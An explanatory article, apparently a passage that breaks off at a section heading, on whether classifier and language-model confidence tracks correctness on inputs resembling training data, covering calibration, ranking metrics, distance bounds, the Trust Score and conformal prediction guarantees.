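# Does a model's confidence track its correctness on inputs that resemble its training data?

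## What the confidence, similarity and correctness of a prediction are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from training data, a set of examples labeled with the right answers. Along with its answer, a network outputs a number that people commonly treat as its confidence. Many arguments that these systems are safe assume that a model is reliable on inputs that resemble its training data, and that when it does get such an input wrong, its confidence will be low. People now make the same assumptions about language models, which answer questions in text.

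A network can be confident and wrong about an input that resembles its training data. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reproduces several test images that a network misread, including a 7 that it classified as a 2, although the training set contains thousands of sevens from the same collection. Suppose the network gave "2" a probability of 99%. That figure is invented but plausible. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an MNIST network that got 1.69% of the test images wrong, and its average confidence on those wrong answers was 86%.

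The example involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. Correctness is whether the answer matches the truth, so anyone who could compute it when using the classifier would not need the classifier. A similarity score measures how close the input is to the training data, and is usually computed without the right answer. A confidence signal is any number, read from a model or computed about it, that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct, though whether it is has to be tested.

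Leaving confidence aside, similarity and correctness give four combinations. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes them with two overlapping sets. One contains the inputs that come from the same source as the training data. The other, called the model's "scope", contains the inputs the model answers correctly. The paper's illustrations use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

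| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | Most ordinary test photographs | An unaltered test photograph of a frog that the network misclassified |
| Far from the training data | A photograph of a cat, brightened by a factor of four, that the network still labelled "cat" | A dinosaur, for which the network has no class |

A model's confidence can be high or low whether or not the input resembles its training data, and whether or not its prediction is correct. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their MNIST network, its average confidence was 91%, higher than on the real digits it misread.

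The training region is the part of the input space that counts as close to the training data, based on a similarity score and a cut-off. A wrong prediction is an in-region error if its input is in this region and a confident error if its confidence signal is above the acceptance threshold, so the misread 7 is both.

### Computing a confidence signal

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

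pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability, the oldest and still the most common confidence signal for classifiers. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the maximum probability to 0.87. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence of neural networks to the exponential, because small additions to the logits cause large changes in the probabilities.

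Entropy uses the whole set of probabilities instead of the largest one:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, reaching ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three classes. In the example, it falls from 0.83 to 0.44 as the logits double. Low entropy means high confidence, so anyone using entropy as a confidence signal has to reverse its sign.

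Language models also compute probabilities. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, these include a probability for each option, and the probability of the option the model picks is called the answer-token probability. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and its probability is spread over all of them. A common workaround is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

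Counting answers in this way measures output consistency, the degree to which a model's answers concentrate on one. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, define it for a question with M options as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

which runs from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when a single option has all the probability. The definition contains no reference to the right answer. Imagine a four-option question on which a model puts 97% on one wrong option and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88, and its chance of answering correctly is 1%. Repetition will not expose an error of this kind, since the model makes the same one nearly every time.

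Another measure is stated confidence, the estimate a language model gives, in words or as a number, when a prompt requests one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its own earlier answer and has it choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) up to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Yax and colleagues ask for a number before the model answers. The timing matters because an estimate made beforehand concerns whether the model will be able to answer correctly, whereas a model that has already answered can also check its answer.

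Researchers can also train a confidence signal. Yax and colleagues attach a probe, a small linear formula, to a language model's internal activations and adjust both the probe and the model until the probe's output matches the model's measured accuracy on a set of questions. The model then has two sets of training data. It learned its task, in this case language and facts, from an enormous text collection, and it learned to estimate its own accuracy from the questions. A claim that confidence is good "near the training data" is ambiguous unless it specifies which set.

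### Computing a similarity score

Raw pixels and raw text are poor material for measuring distance, so most similarity scores begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from the input in such a way that related inputs get similar lists. The score is then often the average distance from the new input to its k nearest neighbours among the training examples. Yax and colleagues use k = 100 and cosine distance:

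d(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ [1 − cos(e(x), e(xⱼ))]

Here e(x) is the embedding of the input, the sum runs over the k nearest training examples xⱼ, and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The training examples in the formula are the questions used to train the model to estimate its accuracy. The embeddings come from a separate, smaller model. In image classification, they more often come from the late layers of the classifier itself. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) credits Sun and colleagues (2022) with showing that plain nearest-neighbour distance between these late-layer embeddings matched the best methods of the time at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

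Another common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, uses one average per class instead of individual neighbours. It is the distance from the input to the nearest class average, measured relative to how widely the training data spread in each direction. Local fit is the model's accuracy on the training or validation examples nearest to the input, so it depends on the model's past performance as well as the input's location.

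### Measuring whether a score is any good

A reliability score is any score used to decide whether to rely on a prediction. It can be based on confidence, similarity or both. The component that applies the score is called a guard.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The standard summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

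ECE = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − average confidence|

with n predictions in a bin and N in all. Say a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 54 are right (90%), and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right (75%). The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, and the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

Ranking is how well a score places correct predictions above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one.

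| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage with the threshold here | Risk with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | no | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | no | 100% | 40% |

The correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The last two columns show the coverage and risk when a guard accepts every prediction with confidence at or above a threshold. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. A higher threshold usually lowers the risk, but it can raise the risk when a wrong prediction has high confidence. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 excludes a correct prediction but keeps the wrong one, so the risk rises from 25% to 33%.

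Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AURC, summarizes the trade-off; lower is better. For the five predictions it is about 0.16. If both errors were at the bottom of the list it would still be 0.09, because the model gets two of the five wrong and those errors are included as coverage approaches 100%. The AURC thus depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the ranking, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends it for that reason. The paper compares two methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in a hundred classes. ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to predict the classifier's probability for the true class, had an AUROC of 0.889. Averaging the softmax output over 50 runs with randomly disabled units had a lower AUROC, 0.875, so it was worse at distinguishing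 errors from correct predictions. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%), and its AURC was better (0.067 against 0.073), meaning that fewer errors were accepted on average across coverage levels.

When errors are rare, a high AUROC can also make a confidence score look better at detecting them than it is. The MNIST network of Hendrycks and Gimpel reached an AUROC of 0.97, but when they treated errors as the positive class, the average precision was 48%. This means that, averaged over thresholds, roughly half of the predictions flagged as possible errors were correct.

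Calibration and ranking are independent. A model that outputs 90% on every input and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every correct answer ties with every wrong one, and a guard can only accept all of its answers or none. A second model, also right 90% of the time, outputs 99% on every correct answer and 98% on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold between the two values would catch every error, but a person who took the 98% literally would be badly misled. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a guard that only accepts or rejects answers needs ranking alone, since the threshold can be set using held-out examples. A person who has to weigh the harm of a mistake against its probability also needs calibration.

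Rounding can make confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Jaeger and colleagues found that, for a very accurate image network on CIFAR-10, standard 32-bit numbers rounded most of the top probabilities to exactly 1, giving correct and incorrect answers the same confidence. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the network or its predictions.

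### What counts as resembling the training data

Correctness is well defined when a question has a definite answer, but whether an input resembles the training data depends on the representation and metric used to measure similarity, and on the cutoff for counting an input as similar.

The choice of representation can make a new kind of object look familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and their embeddings largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. This AUROC compares familiar with unfamiliar inputs, whereas the earlier figures compared right with wrong answers. A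 network trained to recognise dogs would embed the same photographs differently.

The distance metric matters even when the representation is fixed. When Li and colleagues kept only the embedding directions that best set the unfamiliar images apart, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for one set of unfamiliar images gave worse results on others, and choosing them requires having seen the unfamiliar images in advance.

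Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs step by step, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. One way to decide when the photographs stop being "in distribution" is to call a set of images out of distribution once accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues consider this option and note that it applies only to whole sets, not to single images. It would also make the claim that models do well in distribution true by definition, so the claim could not be tested.

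Benchmarks decide by convention which inputs count as resembling the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data, whether or not the model gets them wrong. Researchers usually treat the test portion of the original collection as in distribution and some other collection as out of distribution, but conventions vary. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. Some tasks count only one of the two. The paper also describes a benchmark that trains on the first six MNIST digits and treats the other four as out of distribution. That benchmark would count every 7 as out of distribution, including the misread one, which the usual convention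 counts as in distribution because it is a test image.

A seemingly less arbitrary definition of similarity uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that practically everything then counts as extrapolation.

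Their argument starts from how hulls behave as the number of dimensions grows. On a line, the hull of the training data is the interval from the smallest value to the largest, and with thousands of examples a new point almost always lands inside. In many dimensions, a point is outside if it is more extreme than all the training data in any one direction, and there are many directions. For points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions, Bárány and Füredi (1988) proved that the threshold is about 2^(d/2)/d examples. With fewer, the probability that a new point lands inside tends to zero as d grows. The threshold is already about ten trillion examples at d = 100, and MNIST images have 784 dimensions, one for each pixel.

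Real images do not fill a ball uniformly, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured how many test images lie inside the training hull. They passed the images through a standard pretrained network and kept 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen numbers from the 512 in its embedding. Of the MNIST test images, 95% lay inside the hull with 10 numbers, 52% with 20 and 14% with 30. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the shares were 90%, 26% and 1%. The test images come from the same source as the training images, and networks classify them well. Balestriero and colleagues infer that knowing whether an image is inside the hull is little help in predicting how a model will perform.

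Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts Balestriero and colleagues' counts but disputes their choice of space. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image networks with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images fell inside the hull. The two results are compatible because Balestriero and colleagues had shown that data lying along a single curve can still need exponentially many examples if the curve bends through many dimensions, and the autoencoder in effect straightens the curve. Whether a test image falls inside the hull of the training data therefore depends on the space used to describe it.

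The hull is a poor guide to errors in either case. With 16 numbers, about half of the test images lay inside it, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example. Distance predicted correctness much more reliably, with some exceptions for the weakest networks. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that, in raw pixels, CIFAR-10 test images fall outside the training hull but much closer to it than they would if one shuffled the pixels of all the images. Models therefore tend to be correct more often on inputs close to their training data, though closeness doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

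Most developers of language models do not publish the text their models trained on, so outsiders cannot measure how far a question is from it. Researchers instead use proxies, such as how often a person or fact appears in Wikipedia. These counts indicate how familiar a subject probably is to the model, but not whether the training text contained a particular fact or stated it correctly. The questions used for confidence training are available, and researchers can measure distances to them exactly, but these questions are separate from the text that the model learned its facts from. A question about a common drug may closely resemble thousands of passages in that text, but none of the arithmetic problems used to train the model to estimate its own accuracy.

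## Why closeness to training data does not imply correctness: the theory

A model that is accurate on a training example will also be accurate on a nearby input if neither the model's output nor the true value changes much between the two. Either condition can fail even where training data is plentiful. A short inequality shows how much each condition matters.

### The distance bound

Take a model that predicts a number, such as the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Let f(x) be its prediction for an input x, and y(x) the true value. Let xᵢ be the nearest example in the data from which the model learned its task, at distance d from x. The gap between f(x) and y(x) cannot exceed the sum of three gaps that connect them by way of xᵢ:

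|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ)| + |y(xᵢ) − y(x)|

The middle gap is the model's error on the training example, eᵢ. The gaps on either side of it depend on how quickly the model and the truth change as the input moves. A Lipschitz constant is a cap on that rate: if f has the constant L_f, moving the input by d changes f by at most L_f · d. Writing L_y for the constant of the truth gives

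|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ eᵢ + (L_f + L_y) · d

Suppose the error at xᵢ is 0.1, the distance from xᵢ to x is 0.2 and L_f is 1. If L_y is also 1, the error at x is at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. If L_y is 10, with the same model, input and training example, the bound is 0.1 + 11 × 0.2 = 2.3. This is a worst case, so the actual error could be close to zero, but closeness alone does not rule out an error of 2.3.

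Robotics and control engineers use several versions of this bound. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) uses the same constant L for the model and the true function, so the bound is 2L times the distance plus an allowance for noisy measurements. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) takes the smallest bound over all training examples, because the nearest example does not always give the smallest one. For example, if L_f + L_y is 2, a training example at distance 0.2 with an error of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.9, while one at distance 0.3 with no error gives 0.6.

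*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses a single Lipschitz constant for the difference between the model and the true function. This constant is at most L_f + L_y, and it is much smaller when the model and the true function rise and fall together. In a one-dimensional example, the constant is 0.1919, every point of the interval lies within 0.3633 of a training example, and the largest training error is 0.1161. The error is therefore at most 0.1859 anywhere in the interval. The paper applies the same reasoning to a quadrotor and a robot arm, planning only movements that stay close enough to the training data for the bound to be small.

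Engineers can cap L_f by rescaling the network's weights, but L_y is unknown because the training data reveal the truth only at the training points. Ataei and colleagues assume that the constant is known. Knuth and colleagues estimate theirs from the steepest slopes among sampled pairs of points. Their estimate is high enough with a probability they choose, but that guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Physics gives some reason to expect a robot arm to respond gradually to small changes, but there is no comparable reason to expect medical diagnoses or facts about people to vary gradually.

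The bound also covers classifiers, where f is the model's probability for a class and y is the true probability. If every input has one definite class, y jumps from 0 to 1 between classes, and L_y equals 1/g, where g is the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes. An input closer than g to a correctly labelled training example must belong to the same class. But if g is 0.01 and the nearest training example is typically 0.2 away, this guarantee almost never applies.

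### Causes of error near the training data

The terms of the bound help sort the causes of errors on inputs close to the training data. Confidence can stay high whatever the cause, usually because the nearby training examples agree with each other. Their agreement is evidence about the input only if the model fits them, their labels are right, and the correct answer does not change between them and the input.

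The simplest cause is poor local fit, where eᵢ is large because the model is already wrong on the surrounding training examples. *Tutorial*, a guide to safe and reliable machine learning (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), gives the example of a linear model applied to a problem in which the features interact. With plenty of data, retraining on a fresh sample would give nearly the same line, and so nearly the same wrong prediction. Any confidence signal based on agreement between retrained models will then be high. Poor fit can also affect a small group within a well-covered region. If most of the examples around the group share a label that is wrong for its members, the model may apply that label to them too.

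A model can also be right on the training example but wrong on a nearby input because L_f is large, even though the neighbouring training examples have the correct label for that input. Saria and Subbaswamy call such models fragile. They mention networks that misclassify images with high confidence after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice.

Wrong labels are harder to notice because, in practice, the error eᵢ at xᵢ is measured against the label, so a model that reproduces a wrong label appears to have no error there. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) adds a separate term to the bound for the largest possible labelling error. That works for a sensor that is off by a known amount, but in classification a wrong label is completely wrong. An isolated mistake often stands out because the correct labels around it are different. If an annotator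 wrongly marks every mole of a certain kind as harmless, however, the neighbouring labels are all the same, and nothing in them would lower the model's confidence. Researchers have planted wrong labels in training data to test how confidence changes.

A cliff is a pair of very similar inputs whose true values differ sharply, and it makes L_y large. For example, two prescriptions may differ by one digit in the dose, with one safe and the other lethal. If all the nearby training examples are safe, their labels agree and give no evidence that a lethal dose is close. More data helps only if it includes some of the lethal doses. Cliffs are a familiar problem in chemistry, where researchers have measured how often similar molecules behave differently.

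The representation may also omit the feature that decides the answer. Two inputs with different true values can then have the same embedding, so d is zero and no finite L_y makes the bound hold. Ataei and colleagues note that some network designs can map widely separated inputs to the same features, a failure called feature collapse. The network described earlier, which learned aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then embedded dogs among the cats, had a similar problem. Sometimes the feature was never in the data. Saria and Subbaswamy cite attempts to predict behavioural traits from photographs of faces. Confidence is high when a visible feature predicted the missing one throughout the training data, as a surname might predict a birthplace. This is a spurious correlation, which researchers have studied through proofs and experiments.

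Finally, the outcome may be ambiguous even when everything about the input is known. For example, two patients with identical records may respond differently to a drug. Knuth and colleagues note that two samples with the same input and different outputs make their slope estimate divide by zero, so there may be no finite constant. A calibrated model would have moderate confidence in such cases, but a model that learns from a limited number of examples may be overconfident. If 70% of patients with a certain record recover, there is about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that five such patients all recover, and a model that fits those five closely will then be almost certain of recovery. A missing feature has the same effect, but measuring the feature would remove the ambiguity.

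### Scores based on density and local fit

Saria and Subbaswamy describe two principles for judging single predictions. Under the density principle, the input should be close to training examples, and under the local-fit principle, the model should have been accurate on those examples. Both principles go back at least to 1992, when Leonard, Kramer and Ungar proposed a network that estimates its own reliability. They correspond to d and eᵢ in the distance bound. Neither corresponds to L_y, so a score can satisfy both principles and still miss an abrupt change in the correct output.

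Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, combine the principles in one number. They start from the question of how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample of the same kind of data. The classical way to find out is the bootstrap: draw many new training sets from the original one with replacement, retrain the model on each, and measure the spread of the predictions. Retraining a network hundreds of times is expensive, so Schulam and Saria approximate each retrained model by a single correction to the original parameters. For large training sets, they show, the resulting uncertainty score σ(x) is approximately given by

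σ²(x) ≈ Σᵢ rᵢ² · k(x, xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the model's error on training example i and k is a weight that measures how relevant the example is to x:

k(x, xᵢ) = [∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(xᵢ)]²

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much each parameter of the model affects the prediction at x, and H is the curvature of the training loss. Two inputs are similar here if the same parameter changes would move both predictions, even if the inputs look quite different. By the local-fit principle, σ rises with the model's error on the training examples that matter for an input. For example, if only two examples matter, each with a weight of 0.5, σ is 0.1 when the error on both is 0.1, and 1 when the error on both is 1. Density affects σ through H. Where the training data constrain the parameters tightly, the curvature is high, so H⁻¹ is small and the uncertainty falls. The Laplace approximation, an older score, uses the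 same gradients and curvature without the errors rᵢ, so it reflects density but not local fit.

Schulam and Saria trained small networks on eight standard regression datasets and tested how well each score identified predictions whose error exceeded a given tolerance. For most datasets and tolerances, their score had a higher AUROC than either the Laplace approximation or a pure density estimate. But on data from a power plant, every score's AUROC stayed below 0.56, close to chance.

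The formula also has a weakness when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, as large networks often do. Every rᵢ is then close to zero, so the score is low everywhere, including where the network generalizes badly. Measuring local fit on held-out examples avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with consistently wrong labels, because the held-out examples have the same errors.

Despite these gaps, density and local fit together do predict errors on average. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, use the fact that a common type of network divides the input space into many small regions and computes a different linear function in each. For each region they take a weighted average of the model's training errors, with more weight on nearby regions, and add a penalty for sparse data:

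bound = smoothed error + (1/P) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

Here N is the number of training examples, P is the share of them that effectively surround the region, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The bound limits the smoothed error, not the error on any single input. To argue that the smoothed error approximates the real error well, Ji and colleagues assume that the inputs determine the labels and that the error changes gradually across the representation. Ambiguous inputs violate the first assumption, and abrupt changes in the error violate the second.

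They measured how well the bound separated right from wrong predictions on ordinary test images for two CIFAR-10 networks. Its AUROC was 0.91 for one network and 0.89 for the other. A model that estimated only the density of the training data reached 0.52 and 0.58, so most of the bound's useful information came from something other than density. But the entropy of the network's own output, which is computed without any training examples, matched the bound's AUROC on both networks.

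### The Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare distances to different classes instead of asking how close the training data are overall. Their method first removes from each class a fraction α of its training examples, those in the sparsest surroundings, since these may be outliers or mislabelled. The Trust Score of a prediction is then

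ξ = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class)

with each distance running from the input to the closest remaining example of the class. Imagine that the misread 7 from the MNIST test set lies 1 unit from the nearest training 7 and 2 units from the nearest training 2. The prediction "2" would have a score of 1/2, and the prediction "7" a score of 2/1. A low score is a warning that the classifier has passed over a closer class. Because the score is a ratio, it contains no information about density: distances of 100 and 200 give the same result as 1 and 2.

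Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem that links the score to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for the input. For a margin γ and enough training data, a score below roughly 1 − γ implies that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and a score above roughly 1/(1 − γ) implies that it agrees. With γ = 0.2, these limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem does not cover scores in between. The theorem holds with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once.

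The theorem assumes that the examples of each class lie on or near a smooth, low-dimensional surface, with limited noise around it, and that their density is well behaved. The most important assumption here is that when an input is closer to one class than to another by the margin γ, the closer class is also more probable. This is nearly the same as assuming that closeness implies correctness. It rules out cliffs wider than the margin, and it must hold in the representation used to measure the distances.

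Agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier also does not guarantee a correct answer. If an input belongs to one class with probability 60% and to another with probability 40%, the ideal classifier is wrong 40% of the time. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues say that the score can identify unreasonable decisions but is not guaranteed to predict misclassification. Consistently wrong labels are another problem, because the theorem defines the ideal classifier by the distribution that produced the labels.

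In experiments on five datasets with relatively few features, the Trust Score was consistently better than the classifiers' own confidence at identifying right and wrong predictions. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images it offered little or no improvement, and the authors call their CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Measuring distances in different layers of the network made little difference.

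### How calibration can hide a bad subgroup

One might hope to avoid distances altogether by checking that a model's confidence is calibrated. But calibration is a statement about averages. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 95% confidence. For 900 of the inputs its accuracy is 99%, and for the other 100, which belong to some subgroup, it is 59%:

| | Predictions | Accuracy | Correct |
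|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 900 | 99% | 891 |
| Subgroup | 100 | 59% | 59 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |

The expected calibration error is zero, although the model is overconfident by 36 percentage points on every member of the subgroup. The subgroup accounts for 41 of the 50 errors, and its members may lie well inside the training region.

Saria and Subbaswamy recommend measuring performance separately for each subpopulation of interest. That would expose the problem here, since the sampling error for 100 cases is only about five percentage points. Smaller groups are harder to measure, and with ten cases the sampling error is about 16 points. A single input has only one outcome, right or wrong, but a person deciding whether to rely on one prediction would like a guarantee for that input.

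### Guarantees for averages, single inputs and groups

Conformal prediction works with any model. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers, such as an interval of numbers or a list of possible classes, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, say 95%. This probability is called the coverage of the sets, and it differs from the coverage of a guard.

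The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the model was not trained on. Suppose there are 99. We compute the model's absolute error on each and call the 95th smallest error q. For a new input x, we report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q, where f(x) is the model's prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration set, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the calibration errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad one will have wide intervals, and for any data distribution, which is why statisticians call it distribution-free.

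This guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all inputs, whereas a conditional guarantee would hold for each input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges can have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving training data. If 90% of the cases a model receives were in its training data and it has memorized them, it can achieve 90% coverage while failing on every new case.

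No method can offer a useful distribution-free guarantee for every individual input. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that if the inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. The reason is essentially that no training patient is exactly like the new one when features vary continuously, and outcomes could change abruptly between them. Imagine two worlds that are identical except that patients very close to the new one have completely different outcomes. The training data will almost never include any of those patients, so a method receives the same data in both worlds and must give the same interval. To be right 95% of the time in every such world, it has to allow for every possible outcome. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives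 the same impossibility in a different way.

The distance bound gives a guarantee at every input because it assumes a known limit on how fast the truth can change. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which shows that such a guarantee requires some assumption of this kind.

Barber and colleagues then relax the requirement to 95% coverage within every possible group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. If δ is 10%, a crude way to achieve this is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone. At most 0.5% of all intervals then miss the true value, so even if all the misses fall in one group with 10% of the population, at most 5% of that group's intervals miss. But 99.5% intervals are often much wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method meeting the requirement does essentially better on average width.

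A marginal guarantee still limits how many inputs can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that if the overall miss rate is at most α, coverage is at least 1 − α/δ on at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs. For example, with 95% marginal coverage, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. Otherwise, more than a tenth of the inputs would have miss rates above 50%, and the overall miss rate would exceed 5%. The result needs no assumption about the distribution of the data, but it does not identify which inputs are in the remaining 10%, where coverage may be zero.

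Colombo also derives a tighter version that depends on how much coverage varies between inputs. With the variance of 0.007 that he estimated on CIFAR-10, the 50% rises to about 70%, ignoring the allowance for estimation error. But he estimates the variance by averaging over each input's nearest neighbours, so the improvement depends on nearby inputs having similar coverage.

The main reply to the impossibility results is that useful guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately. In the doctor's case, patients under 25 would get intervals based on the errors for calibration patients under 25. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) notes that this leaves a smaller calibration set for each group. The method also requires groups that do not overlap, but a patient may be both under 25 and diabetic.

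*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) removes that restriction. Its method fits a threshold that varies with the groups an input belongs to, and it guarantees at least the chosen coverage in every group on any finite list. A non-randomized version may exceed the chosen coverage by at most d / ((n + 1)p), where d is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration examples and p is the group's share of the population. With a 95% target, ten groups and 10,000 calibration examples, coverage in a group with a 10% share lies between 95% and about 96%. For a group with a 1% share, the lower limit is still 95%, but the upper limit exceeds 100% and is useless. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group guarantees to groups defined by the true label as well as the input.

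Another natural choice is the group of people most similar to the patient. Barber and colleagues consider guarantees that hold on average within every ball (all inputs within some distance of a centre) that contains at least a share δ of the population. Their method gives intervals close to the best of their type if the number of dimensions is well below δn/(ln n)², up to a constant. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, this expression is about 12, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. They also prove a version of the impossibility result for balls when the number of dimensions is at least 2n + 1.

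Assuming that the truth is smooth also allows approximate guarantees at single inputs, but high dimensions again greatly increase the data needed. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives an error in local coverage that shrinks like (ln n / n) raised to the power s/(2s + d), where d is now the number of dimensions and s describes how smooth the problem is. If we ignore the logarithm and set s = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about four million times as much in twenty.

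Zhou and colleagues group inputs by how reliable the classifier seems to be on them, which avoids measuring distance in many dimensions. They train a second model, the audit model, on recent labelled cases to predict whether the classifier will be right. They then guarantee coverage separately for inputs above and below chosen levels of predicted reliability, such as 50%, 70% and 90%. This method doesn't require naming the vulnerable groups in advance, but it does need an audit model that can distinguish them from other inputs. If the audit model assigned the same reliability to the 59% subgroup and the 99% group in the earlier example, the guarantee would again average over both.

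## Experiments that plant misleading patterns or wrong labels in the training data

The cause of a confident error on an ordinary dataset is hard to trace because nobody knows exactly what the training data contained or which part of it the model relied on. Researchers who write the data themselves can change one feature and leave everything else the same. They have done this for two of the causes described above, spurious correlations and wrong labels, in the data from which the model learned its task.

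### Surnames that predict birthplaces

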